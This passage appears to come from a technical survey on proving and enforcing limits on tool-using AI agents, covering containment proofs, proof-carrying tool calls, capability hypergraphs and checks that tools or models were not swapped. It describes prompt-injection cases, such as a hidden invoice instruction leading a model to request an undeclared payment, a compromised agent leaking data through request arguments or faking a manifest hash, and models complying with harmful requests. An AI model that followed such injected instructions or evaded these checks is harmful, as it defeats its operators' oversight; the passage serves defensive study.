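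Suppose the operator connects the tool that edits supplier records and adds "edit a record" to the forms of action. The refinement proof handles each form of action separately, so it now lacks an argument for edits. The policy needs a rule for edits, and someone has to prove that the framework follows it.

The operator might instead add the tool's name to an approved list in the framework's settings. A proof that works for any such list still holds, because the framework still calls only the tools on the list. But the security team has to compare the changed list with the declared set *D* that they approved. Permitting an action such as "run this shell command" would make the guarantee nearly meaningless, since that one action could do almost anything.

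### Three layers for agent skills

Metere tries to prove containment for an agent skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts. Once a skill reaches the "formal" level of evidence, the runtime no longer requires a person to approve the irreversible actions in the skill's manifest. The proof has three layers.

*Static analysis* covers the scripts. An analyser reads each script without running it and works out every effect the script could have. It should list too many effects rather than too few. If a script uses a construct such as `eval`, which runs text as code, the analyser has to treat the script as able to do anything. The script passes if all its possible effects are in the manifest. Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its manifest declares network access and reading from a cache folder, but the analysis finds that the script also writes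 to the cache. The operator then has to declare the write or change the script.

*Typed dispatch* covers the model's requests. Only one function in the runtime can carry out a request, and its type accepts only requests whose capability is in the manifest. A type checker confirms that the rest of the code respects this restriction, and a separate inspection confirms that no code path bypasses the function. Because requests arrive at runtime, some code must still check each one, but the types prevent a programmer from omitting the check. Typed dispatch does not cover what a script does after a permitted request starts it, so the skill also needs static analysis.

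Metere uses *bounded search* to check the log. It searches all sessions up to a chosen length for any change outside the system that no approved request in the log accounts for. For longer sessions, Metere relies on the runtime, which compares outside changes with the approved requests in the log each time it empties its buffer of pending actions.

According to Metere's composition theorem, a skill that passes all three layers satisfies capability containment in every session if the runtime also makes that comparison. The theorem does not follow from the definitions, because Metere's containment also counts refused requests. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the model to request an undeclared payment, the dispatch function blocks the request and no money moves. But the request is still in the session's record, so containment fails even though all three layers worked.

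One step of the proof is wrong. Typed dispatch ensures that no undeclared request reaches the outside world, but this doesn't show that no undeclared request appears in the record, as the proof claims. Typed dispatch can't guarantee that because it acts only after the model has made a request.

A weaker version of the theorem holds. Let *C*ᵣᵤₙ contain the capabilities of the requests that the runtime carries out, together with the effects of the scripts. Then *C*ᵣᵤₙ ⊆ *D* follows from static analysis and typed dispatch, as long as the analyser misses nothing and no path bypasses the dispatch function. This is close to what Moon and Varshney prove for a framework. Refused requests are still worth recording as part of monitoring, because they show how often the model tries to exceed its permissions.

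The bounded search scales poorly. With |*D*| declared capabilities, each step has |*D*| + 1 possibilities, including one for anything undeclared, so there are (|*D*| + 1)^*K* sessions of length *K*. Metere argues that the search is feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight steps, which gives 11⁸, or about 214 million, sessions. But the stated length of the runtime's buffer is about 100 requests, and ten capabilities give 11¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, sessions of that length.

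In the worked example, Metere reports that the solver Z3 ruled out violations in sessions of up to 100 requests within a few seconds. This is plausible because Z3 reasons about many cases at once. However, the paper's implementation section describes the released software as needing no solver and trying sessions one by one. Once the operator has declared the cache write, the example has three capabilities, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) sessions of length 100. One-by-one search would reach only 13 or 14 steps for three capabilities with the same effort that covers eight steps for ten.

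A proof by induction could avoid the limit. If the runtime handles each request the same way regardless of earlier requests, a correct log is an invariant, and checking each kind of request once covers sessions of any length. If earlier requests matter, the invariant has to include the relevant history. Induction takes more thought than a search, but the proofs for Morello and PocketFlow both use it.

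The released static analysis also falls short of the theorem's requirement for an analyser that never misses an effect. It searches for text patterns that indicate network access, file writes and other effects, so it can miss a call written in an unusual way. The software passes its 53 tests, but that doesn't establish that the patterns are complete. On this evidence, a skill that passes the released software's checks meets Metere's "tested" level but not yet the "formal" one.

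Metere also claims that a compromised model can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits in one request, which is two bits for a skill with three capabilities. This limit covers only which capability the request names. A permitted request also has arguments, such as a web address or the text of a draft, which can contain far more than two bits. Metere acknowledges separately that containment does not limit what the model reveals in ordinary messages to the user.

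The design handles changed scripts well because the runtime repeats the analysis when it loads a skill and compares the result with the signed one. A script with new effects therefore does not inherit the old approval. Proving that the approved tools are the ones running is a separate problem.

### A proof with every call

In Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi's *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent has to supply a new proof for each tool call it requests. The parties agree in advance on conditions that must always hold, and each proof has to show that the call preserves them. A program called the Airlock holds the credentials, checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

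The main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency's agent that will arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In the sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement the agent must prove is false, and the Airlock rejects the call. Later, the agent tries to follow an e-mailed instruction to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. It can reject both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the attack.

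The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Each tool *T* comes with a model *D*_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which lists the states *s*′ that the system might pass through if the tool runs on input *i* from state *s*. *C*(*s*) means that state *s* satisfies the contract. The agent may see only part of the state, so the proof has to cover every state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. For each such state, it must establish two things:

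- ∃*s*′ *D*_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′): the tool's model covers this call.
- ∀*s*′ (*D*_T(*i*, *s*, *s*′) → *C*(*s*′)): every state that the call could lead to satisfies the contract.

If the model were not required to cover the call, a call it left out would pass automatically, because "every listed result is acceptable" is true when no results are listed. The empty policy in the PocketFlow test passed for the same reason.

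Suppose the invoice assistant has a payment tool and a monthly limit of €10,000, of which €9,200 is already spent, and the tool's model allows for a fee of up to €20. A payment of €750 would bring the total to at most €9,970, so there is a proof that it stays within the limit. There is no such proof for a payment of €790, which could bring the total to €10,010. An ordinary runtime could check this with arithmetic, without a proof. The method is more useful where no simple rule can decide whether a call is safe, because the agent has to find the proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

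The state may change while the agent works on its proof. Each request therefore sets a limit on how many of the Airlock's own control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must hold after any number of steps up to that limit. If more steps pass, the request expires.

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements |
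| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can lead to, even midway through a call |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in an acceptable state, and the Airlock's own steps keep it in one |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and makes exactly the call whose proof it checked |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world |
| Adequacy | Keeping to the contract gives the parties the protection they want |
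| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock |

The assumptions from sound checking to execution integrity imply that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, as far as the tools can report. If fidelity and adequacy also hold, the protection extends to the real world. With isolation, nobody has to examine the agent, because it cannot cause anything the tools' models leave out.

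Fidelity and adequacy are the assumptions about the world, and mathematics alone can't settle them. If a payment provider charges a fee that its terms don't mention, the records can show a total within the limit even though more money has left the account. The meaning of a record also matters, because "the hotel issued a confirmation" remains true after the hotel cancels, while "the room is reserved" doesn't. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an inadequate contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every call could satisfy it and still leave the family with a useless trip. They suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, such as the hotel for keeping the reservation.

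If isolation holds, replacing the agent requires no new argument about what the tools do. But the new model may be worse at finding proofs. The Airlock would then reject more of its calls, and the assistant could lose a declared ability even though containment still held. Changing vendors also affects privacy if the model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent reads, even when every tool call has a proof. The parties have to decide whether the contract allows this.

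A new tool takes more work because it needs a model, a proof that the model covers what the tool does, and a proof that the tool keeps the records true. Someone must also check that the new tool and the existing ones do not affect each other in ways that their models leave out. If they don't, the older proofs about individual tools still hold, and nobody has to repeat them for each combination. This check does not cover whether permitted tools can combine into something new that the contract fails to rule out.

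The mathematics is further along than the evidence about practical use. Ciliberto and colleagues provide a version of the definitions and proofs verified in Lean, a proof checker. They leave for later work how often an agent can find its proofs in time and what resources that takes. They add that an evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations, which Qin and colleagues' criterion for their robot shield did not do.

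### Which updates void which proof

Some updates change the software or the list of declared permissions that a proof describes, and someone then has to redo part of the proof. Others leave the proof correct but make one of its assumptions false. A false assumption is more dangerous because the proof checker will not report it. For example, if an administrator gave the assistant's database account write access, the lookup tool might then be able to change records, but every proof would still pass the checker.

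| Update | Containment verification | Three-layer skill proof | Proof-carrying contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, prompt, memory or reasoning budget | Proof stands | Proof stands | Proof stands if the agent is still isolated |
| New tool for editing supplier records | Add a case for the new action, or review the longer approved list | Repeat the dispatch check and the search with the new manifest, and analyse any new scripts | Model the tool, prove that the model covers it, and check it against the other tools |
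| Changed script behind an existing tool | Proof still checks, but the script may now act outside the interface | Repeat the static analysis | Prove again that the tool's model covers it |
| New orchestration or runtime code | Redo the refinement proof | Repeat the dispatch check | Show again that the Airlock runs as specified |
| `lookup_supplier` starts to create records under the same name | Proof still checks, but a permitted lookup now writes | Proof still checks, but the manifest describes the tool wrongly | Proof still checks, but the tool's model is incomplete |

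## Capabilities that arise from combining tools

In the invoice example, the company's payment system automatically pays each approved invoice every Friday, using the bank account listed in the supplier's record. Suppose the operator connects the record-editing tool to the assistant and adds it to the declaration. Every edit is then a permitted action, so a proof that the assistant's actions stay within its permissions still holds. But if the assistant changes an account number on Thursday, the supplier's money goes to the new account on Friday. The assistant can therefore decide where the company's money goes, and no entry in the declaration covers that capability.

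Checking each part alone would not reveal the problem. The payment run had worked for years without trouble, and a tool for editing supplier records does little harm if no payments depend on them. The payment run isn't one of the assistant's tools, so a review of the tool list would miss it.

### Combination rules and closure

In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) represents such cases with a *capability hypergraph*, a framework from an earlier paper by the same author. A hypergraph is a graph whose arrows can start from several nodes at once, so a single arrow can represent a capability that requires all of those nodes together.

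A capability hypergraph is a pair (*V*, 𝓕), where *V* is a finite set of capabilities and 𝓕 is a finite set of combination rules. A rule (*S*, *v*) means that a system with every capability in *S* also has *v*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is *A* together with every capability obtained by applying the rules repeatedly. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains nothing in *F*.

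For the invoice assistant, *A* has to include the payment run, because the assistant can influence it. The starting set is therefore {invoices, lookup, drafts, edit, pay}. Suppose the security team has written two rules and forbids both outputs:

- *Redirect rule*: {edit, pay} → redirect. The system can decide where payments go.
- *Outsider rule*: {invoices, redirect} → outsider. Someone who sends an invoice can hide an instruction in it and so choose where a payment goes.

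The algorithm gives each rule a counter of its missing inputs and puts the starting capabilities in a queue. It takes one capability at a time from the queue and lowers the counter of every rule that needs it by one. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's output to the queue, unless the system already has it.

| Capability taken from the queue | Missing from redirect rule | Missing from outsider rule | Added to the queue |
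|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | |
| invoices | 2 | 1 | |
| lookup | 2 | 1 | |
| drafts | 2 | 1 | |
| edit | 1 | 1 | |
| pay | 0 | 1 | redirect |
| redirect | 0 | 0 | outsider |
| outsider | 0 | 0 | |

The closure contains both forbidden capabilities, so the set is unsafe. Without the editing tool, each rule would still have been missing one input when the queue emptied, and the closure would have contained only the four starting capabilities.

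The algorithm runs in time proportional to *n* + *mk* for *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* inputs each, because every capability leaves the queue at most once and every counter falls at most *k* times. For 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules with up to four inputs, that is about 4,200 steps. The ordered list of rules that fired is also a certificate that a small program can check. Here the certificate has two lines, and a security team could read it without software.

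The result depends on how finely the team divides the capabilities. Suppose the operator replaced the tool with one that can edit suppliers' phone numbers but not their bank details. "Edit" would then count as a different capability, so the redirect rule would lack an input and the set of capabilities would be safe again.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

The invoice example also proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Let *A* = {edit} and *B* = {pay}, and suppose the redirect rule is the only rule and "redirect" is the only forbidden capability. Neither set contains both of the rule's inputs, so cl(*A*) = {edit} and cl(*B*) = {pay}, and both sets are safe. Their union contains both inputs, so its closure contains "redirect".

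Two safe sets *A* and *B* can have an unsafe union only if some rule has more than one input. If every rule has a single input, each new capability in cl(*A* ∪ *B*) comes from one earlier capability, which was already in cl(*A*) or cl(*B*). Then cl(*A* ∪ *B*) equals cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), so the union is safe whenever both sets are. A diagram with only arrows from one tool to another therefore can't represent the problem unless it includes a node for the pair.

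Computer security has older results like this theorem. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough's finding that connecting two systems that each have non-interference (roughly, that secret activity has no effect on what outsiders can observe) can produce a system that lacks it. For a company, the theorem means that two departments can each approve a tool correctly and still create an unsafe system by connecting the two tools.

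An operator who has stored the closure *C* can quickly check a newly written rule (*S*, *v*). If *C* is missing at least one input in *S*, the rule cannot fire, so the closure stays the same and the check takes at most |*S*| steps. If *C* contains every input, the new closure is cl(*A* ∪ {*v*}), and the operator has to check whether it contains anything forbidden. This takes at most another full run, on the order of *n* + *mk* steps.

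A rule that passes the check is safe only for the current set of tools. If the security team had written the redirect rule before anyone connected the editing tool, the check would have ended when it found "edit" missing. Connecting the tool later supplies that input, so the operator has to update the closure for every new tool as well as every new rule.

### Results that fail

Some of the further claims in the framework's original paper are false. One is the theorem that gains diminish, meaning that a tool adds no more to the closure of a larger set than to that of a smaller one. The paper's three-node example refutes this. Adding "pay" to an empty set adds one capability to the closure, but adding it to a set that contains "edit" adds two, "pay" and "redirect". The theorem holds if every rule has a single input, but the framework is meant to handle rules with more than one input.

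The error matters because the paper uses the theorem to justify a greedy search, which repeatedly picks the tool with the largest immediate gain. The paper claims that this search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose two tools together enable 100 further capabilities but separately enable none, while each of several other tools enables one. A greedy search for two tools would choose from the others and gain four capabilities, counting the tools themselves, whereas the best pair would gain 102. Similarly, an operator who has connected ten tools with little effect can't conclude that the eleventh will have little effect too.

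The paper also has a lemma about safe first steps, which uses a frontier of capabilities that are safe to add and are each the only missing input of some rule. According to the lemma, every safe addition from outside the closure lies in this frontier. This fails when a combination needs two missing tools. Suppose that reconciling the accounts requires reading invoices, bank statements and the ledger, and the assistant can only read invoices. Connecting the bank statements is safe, but the rule would still lack the ledger, so bank statements are not in the frontier. The proof assumes that the closure grew because some rule lacked only one input, but it may have grown only because it now includes the new tool.

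The lemma supports the paper's main practical result, an "audit surface" that is supposed to account for everything the system could safely acquire. Without the lemma, the audit surface can omit the ability to reconcile accounts. Its contents are still useful, since each frontier item is one safe step from completing a rule.

An auditor can quickly check whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe. The auditor computes the closure of the set, then computes it again with each member left out, which takes seven runs for a set of six capabilities. The original paper and Spera's follow-up also wrongly describe this problem as coNP-complete, which would make a fast algorithm very unlikely. If they were right, this short procedure would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can still take very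 long. If a forbidden result needs ten inputs and either of two tools can supply each one, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets of tools.

Contrary to the other claim, many processors working in parallel could greatly speed up a check for whether joint rules add anything. The check only has to follow the single-input rules and then look for one joint rule whose inputs are all present and whose output is new. The claim that parallel processing would not help much is more plausible for checking whether the closure contains one particular forbidden capability, which is what a security team would want to know.

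The closure algorithm, the theorem on unsafe unions and the check for new rules all still apply. Every subset of a safe set is also still safe, because removing a capability can only shrink the closure. However, this subset result depends on how the team models safeguards. For example, if a manager has to confirm every change of bank details, removing that step makes the system more dangerous. The rules cannot express "unless", so the team would have to list "unconfirmed changes take effect" as a capability and add it to the set when it removes the safeguard.

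### How common joint dependencies are

Spera draws on a corpus of 900 multi-tool trajectories, which are records of the tools used in a task. The original study found that 42.6% of them contained at least one joint dependency (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in the 500 trajectories from the ToolBench dataset and 36.5% in the 400 from TaskBench. The study also describes two other datasets but lists their results as pending.

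Neither dataset records agents at work in a company, although the study describes these as real agent trajectories. *ToolLLM* (2023) built ToolBench by collecting 16,464 web services, then having ChatGPT invent instructions that involved them and search for a sequence of calls to carry out each instruction.

The TaskBench figure for joint dependencies depends partly on how the dataset was built. To create *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) drew a graph of tools, sampled pieces of it, and had GPT-4 write an instruction to fit each piece. They sampled single tools, chains and branching structures in the ratio 3:7:8, and the trajectory study used the branching ones, in which a tool can depend on several others. For 40 "daily life" services such as web search and shopping, they allowed a link between any two tools in either order, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 links.

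The labelling rule can also misidentify joint dependencies. It counts a set of tools *S* as jointly necessary for a result *v* if the trajectory includes all of *S* and no chain of single-input rules leads to *v*. But *v* may not need every tool in *S*. For example, if one tool is enough but nobody has listed that single-input rule, the case can look like a joint dependency. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the sample by hand, and their agreement on the ToolBench part was high (κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). That figure measures their agreement with each other, not the accuracy of the automatic rule, which the study acknowledges may overcount or undercount.

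A joint dependency is usually harmless, as when a translation tool needs both a document and a target language. The 42.6% figure is some evidence that rules with several inputs are common enough to need a hypergraph, but it doesn't measure how often tools combine to produce a forbidden capability.

Wang and colleagues measured how often pairing agent skills produces a forbidden combination of capabilities that neither skill has alone. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used text patterns to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. On their own, 651 skills matched none of the ten, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills matched at least one.

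Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks and the rest were false alarms, which means that at most 6.8% of the pairs are risky. The estimate is based on 200 matches that a person reviewed with help from two language models, weighted by how common each combination was. The most common match, reading files plus sending data, was a real risk in only two of the 20 cases reviewed, and a rule against that combination would flag many ordinary office assistants.

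Installing a risky pair of skills does not make a model misuse them. In one control, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The closure therefore describes what the system could do, and whether the system does it depends on the model and the request.

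Some harmful results appear only when skills are combined. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) paired a skill that only finds things with one that acts on them, and counted a trial as harmful only if something changed in the simulated environment. The rate of harmful trials was near zero for single skills and reached 33.6% for pairs. In another test, the model treated one skill's advice as formal approval, and risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. A hypergraph whose nodes are all permissions would not show this effect, because the permissions stay the same.

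### What one agent's tools could reach

When a system has a general-purpose tool, the names on its tool list are a poor guide to what it can do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools during one session and sort them into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file, reaching the network or publishing something. The agent listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared after it used a search function. The first 43 already covered all ten classes.

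For each of the ten classes of effect, Takashita then worked out what would happen if someone removed every tool whose description included that effect, except the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. Five effects were still reachable, all through the shell. The other five were not, because the shell lacked the credentials they needed. The inventory covers one session of one agent, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. It also leaves out any approval step that might block a particular call.

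Lists of forbidden names fail in ordinary programs for a similar reason. Takashita protected a trading application with a test that searched one file for forbidden function names. One name on the list appeared nowhere in the code, and the list omitted the functions that placed orders. When Takashita planted eight faults in a copy of the application, the name search found two, and a checker that followed the paths between functions found all eight.

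In a hypergraph, a shell should therefore be treated as having every effect that its account, credentials and network access allow. This matches the cautious treatment of `eval` in the analysis of skill scripts. The closure may become so large that the set is unsafe from the start, but this describes the system fairly, and the operator can shrink the closure by removing credentials.

### Who writes the rules

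These guarantees hold only if someone has written down every combination rule. If a rule is missing, the closure is too small, and the algorithm reports a dangerous set as safe.

Accountants have already done some of this work for the invoice assistant. AGA's *Procurement and Payables/Disbursements* (2015), a guide from an association of government accountants, uses the term "incompatible duties" for steps that the same person or small group should not control together, such as initiating and approving an action. First Reference's *Segregation of duties and accounts payable* advises companies to separate maintaining the supplier file from approving invoices and issuing payments, which is almost exactly the redirect rule.

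But not every checklist includes this rule. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Self-Assessment Tool Vendor Payments* (2023) has six questions on separating duties, and none mentions the supplier file. A later question is whether only authorised employees can change that file. An assistant with an authorised account would pass that check, so a security team that copied this checklist would miss the rule. The document includes a warning that it does not cover all circumstances.

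Rules for new tools are harder to find because even a single tool's effects may be unknown. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that methods that depend on a tool's requirements and effects usually assume someone has supplied them, and it tries to learn them from evidence instead. Published descriptions are unreliable. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code, and 24.8% of the mismatches it found were undeclared side effects. For example, a lookup tool that creates records without declaring it would not trigger a rule about editing records.

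In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) label tools by their individual risk and hide high-risk ones from a model until it is authorised to use them, but they acknowledge that these labels miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. Reading the source code can also miss these combinations, because a model or user often chooses the links between tools while the system is running. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) makes this point about ordinary code analysis and uses a scanner that looks for possible chains. The paper classes 8,422 of its 27,123 reported findings as tool chains. These are candidates for rules, and someone still has to judge which are real.

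Safety engineers have a more systematic way to look for rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes starting from the possible harms and working back to requirements that software can enforce when the agent calls a tool. For the invoice assistant, the team would start with "money reaches the wrong account" and ask what could cause it, which would probably lead them to the payment run.

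A checker can also refuse to run if its map is incomplete. Takashita's checker does this when the code contains a destination that the map doesn't list. But on a second application, it reported three entry points that could reach a dangerous function when there were 11. It could not detect certain kinds of link, so it could not flag them as missing from the map.

An incomplete set of rules can still prevent known attacks. *Unsafe Only in Combination* represents dangerous combinations, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out, as weighted links in a hypergraph, and alters tool calls that would complete them. Across three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 27.03% to 1.18%. This is strong evidence that the method works against the combinations tested, but not that it would work against combinations nobody has thought of.

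*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing tool combinations by restricting where data can go. Every piece of data carries a list of permitted destinations. When a tool combines two pieces, the result keeps only the destinations that both allow, so data can lose permissions along a chain of tools but cannot gain any. Suppose text from an invoice may go into drafts and onto the clerk's screen, while data from the supplier table may go into drafts and back into the table. Anything made from both may go only into drafts. An account number that an outsider put in an invoice could then never reach a supplier's record, however many tools handled it.

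The guarantee holds only if the tools' manifests are correct and the data moves along routes that the enforcing software can monitor. Someone also has to decide that invoice text must not reach the bank-details field, but that one decision covers every chain of monitored tools that could carry the text there, including chains through tools the operator has not connected yet.

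## Tying a declaration to the system that is running

The permission proofs and combination rules for the invoice assistant describe the tools that the security team examined. If another company runs the supplier lookup on its own servers and replaces the code three months after approval, the declaration may become false even though nobody at the invoice company has changed anything. The same can happen if the vendor starts serving a different model under the old name. The operator therefore needs a way to check that the running system is still the one the declaration describes.

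Tools built for MCP change often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed the description, packages or addresses they advertise. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Some of these changes may be harmless rewording. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying, because the new host could run entirely different code. The registry cannot show changes to the tools, since none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition.

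Tools also disappear, and each loss breaks retention for anyone who relied on the tool. In the sample *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed, developers later modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that were still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

### Change notices

An MCP server can notify clients that its tool list has changed, but only if they have subscribed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client subscribes by opening a long-lived request that lists the types of notification it is to receive. The server replies with the types it has agreed to send, leaving out any it does not support. The client should compare this reply with its request, or it may wait for notifications that will never come.

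The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with a stored copy. This is easier if the server returns tools in a fixed order, as Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends. A client that only refreshes its copy will offer the model any new tool immediately. To protect the approval, the client has to hold back new and altered tools until someone has compared them with the declared set.

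Notices can also fail to arrive. The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that servers send them. If a local connection drops, the subscription ends and the client must subscribe again. Fetching the full list at that point would also catch any change whose notice was missed. Some clients may ignore notices. *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, reports that the editor did not act on them during a session.

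Even if every notice arrived, clients would learn only about changes to the tool list. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit automatically sends a notice when a server registers, updates or disables a tool, or edits its description. But if a developer changes the code behind `lookup_supplier` without changing its entry, the list stays the same and the toolkit sends no notice.

### Signed agent cards

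An A2A agent can sign its card so that clients can detect tampering. A2A makes signing optional and sets out how to check a signature:

1. Remove the signatures and any default values that the format leaves out, then put the rest of the card into a standard form, with the keys in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. Find the signer's public key, either in a store of trusted keys or at a web address given in the signature.
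3. Check the signature against the standard form of the card, and reject expired or revoked keys.

The standard form matters because a signature covers exact bytes, and two programs can write the same card with different spacing. Clients should verify at least one signature before they trust a card. But *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verification as separate options, so a provider can sign every card even if its clients never check the signatures.

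A valid signature also doesn't prove that a provider is trustworthy. A forger could sign a false card and include the address of their own key, and all three steps would succeed. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key.

Clients keep copies of cards, so they may not notice a change right away. A2A recommends that servers label each card with a tag derived from either its version number or a hash of its content. When a client's copy expires, the client sends the tag back and downloads the card again only if the tag has changed. If a provider derives the tag from the version number and edits a skill without raising that number, clients will keep the old card, a problem that using a hash avoids.

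A signature shows who issued the card, but the card may still be wrong. If the assistant's vendor replaces the model without updating the card, the old signature remains valid.

### Capability-bound certificates

A capability-bound certificate goes further than a signed card because access depends on the tools that are connected now. Its manifest lists details of each tool, such as its name, version and input schema. The issuer hashes the manifest to produce a short fingerprint that changes if the manifest changes. The issuer then signs a certificate containing this hash, the declared model's name and an expiry date.

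Let *S*(*t*) be the manifest of the tools connected at time *t*, *H* the hash function, and *h* the hash in the certificate. The access rule is:

If *H*(*S*(*t*)) ≠ *h*, deny access.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different manifests with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function. If the hashes match, the manifests can be treated as identical.

Suppose the security team signs a certificate for the assistant's original three tools. When the operator connects the record-editing tool, the manifest has four entries and its hash no longer equals *h*. The runtime then refuses every request, including requests to read invoices, until the security team issues a new certificate. The same happens if the operator removes a tool or corrects a typo in the manifest's text.

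This rule requires the two lists to match exactly, but the security team only needs every tool the system runs to be on the approved list. The rule also stops the clerks' work whenever the lists differ. A less strict design would hash each tool separately, so the runtime could keep running the three approved tools and block only the fourth.

The formal property stated for these certificates is too strong because it implies that one mismatch blocks access permanently. But if the operator disconnects the fourth tool, the original manifest returns, its hash equals *h* again, and a runtime that compares hashes will restore access. A new certificate would also restore it. The rule does imply that the runtime denies access while the manifest and the certificate differ.

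The rule also requires that the hash be computed honestly. If the agent computes it, a compromised agent could hash the old manifest while using the new tools. The runtime should instead compute the hash from the tools it has actually connected.

Hashing a manifest of ten tools takes about five microseconds, which is negligible. Human review takes far more time, since ten tools that each change once a week would need about 520 reviews a year. A wildcard entry such as `web_search@^2.0`, which accepts later releases in the 2.x series, reduces that number but also lets through releases that nobody has reviewed.

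### Changes that a hash misses

The operator cannot see the code of a closed remote tool, so the manifest can include only what the provider publishes. If `lookup_supplier` starts creating an empty record after each failed search, as in the earlier example, the hash still matches and the runtime allows the call.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools change without a new version by sending the same inputs to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the installed version numbers had not changed. The sample is small, and a response can change because of new data as well as new code, but an unchanged version number clearly did not guarantee that these tools would behave the same way.

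Their remedy is to record a tool's responses to a bank of test inputs when the tool is approved. Later, the client secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, after removing details such as timestamps that always change. In one test, ten tools were replaced with altered versions. For eight of them, a check with 32 random inputs accepted the altered version only 0.6% of the time. For the other two, no input in the bank triggered the difference, so the check always accepted the altered version.

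Chen and colleagues also tried the check inside a working agent. With the check, the number of tasks that used corrupted tool data fell from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16, while the agent's success rate stayed the same. An operator who tracked only whether tasks were completed would have missed both the corruption and the improvement.

The altered supplier lookup could pass this kind of check if it still replies "no match" after creating the empty record. A tester could catch the change by searching for the same missing supplier twice, since the second search might find the new record. Tests of a tool that can write data should run on a separate test account, because the tests may change records.

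Checks also need a schedule, since a remote tool can change at any time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends binding approvals to content and periodically checking all the servers. Rechecking mainly the servers that had changed before left too many stale descriptions undetected.

### Replaying requests to detect a swapped model

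A certificate can name the declared model, but a vendor could run a cheaper one under that name. In a replay check, the operator reruns a recorded request on the declared model with the same settings and compares the new answer with the recorded one. This requires access to a trusted copy of the model. If only the vendor hosts the model, the operator can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

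Two stronger methods avoid comparing answers. Secure hardware can attest which program produced an answer, if the vendor's servers have it. A cryptographic proof can cover the model's entire calculation, but generating one takes about two minutes for a model with seven billion weights. (Cryptographic proofs about how a model's weights changed address a different question.)

Passing several replay checks limits how often the running model can differ from the declared one. Let *p* be the share of requests on which the running model's answer would fail the comparison. If the operator picks *n* requests at random and independently, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

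Choose a small probability α, such as 0.05. Any *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below α is hard to reconcile with a perfect result. The largest *p* that remains plausible satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α. Calling that value ε and solving for it gives:

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 95% confidence, *p* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*). For 100 passed checks and α = 0.05, the bound ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. If the true share were higher than that, a run of 100 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the operator needs 299 passes.

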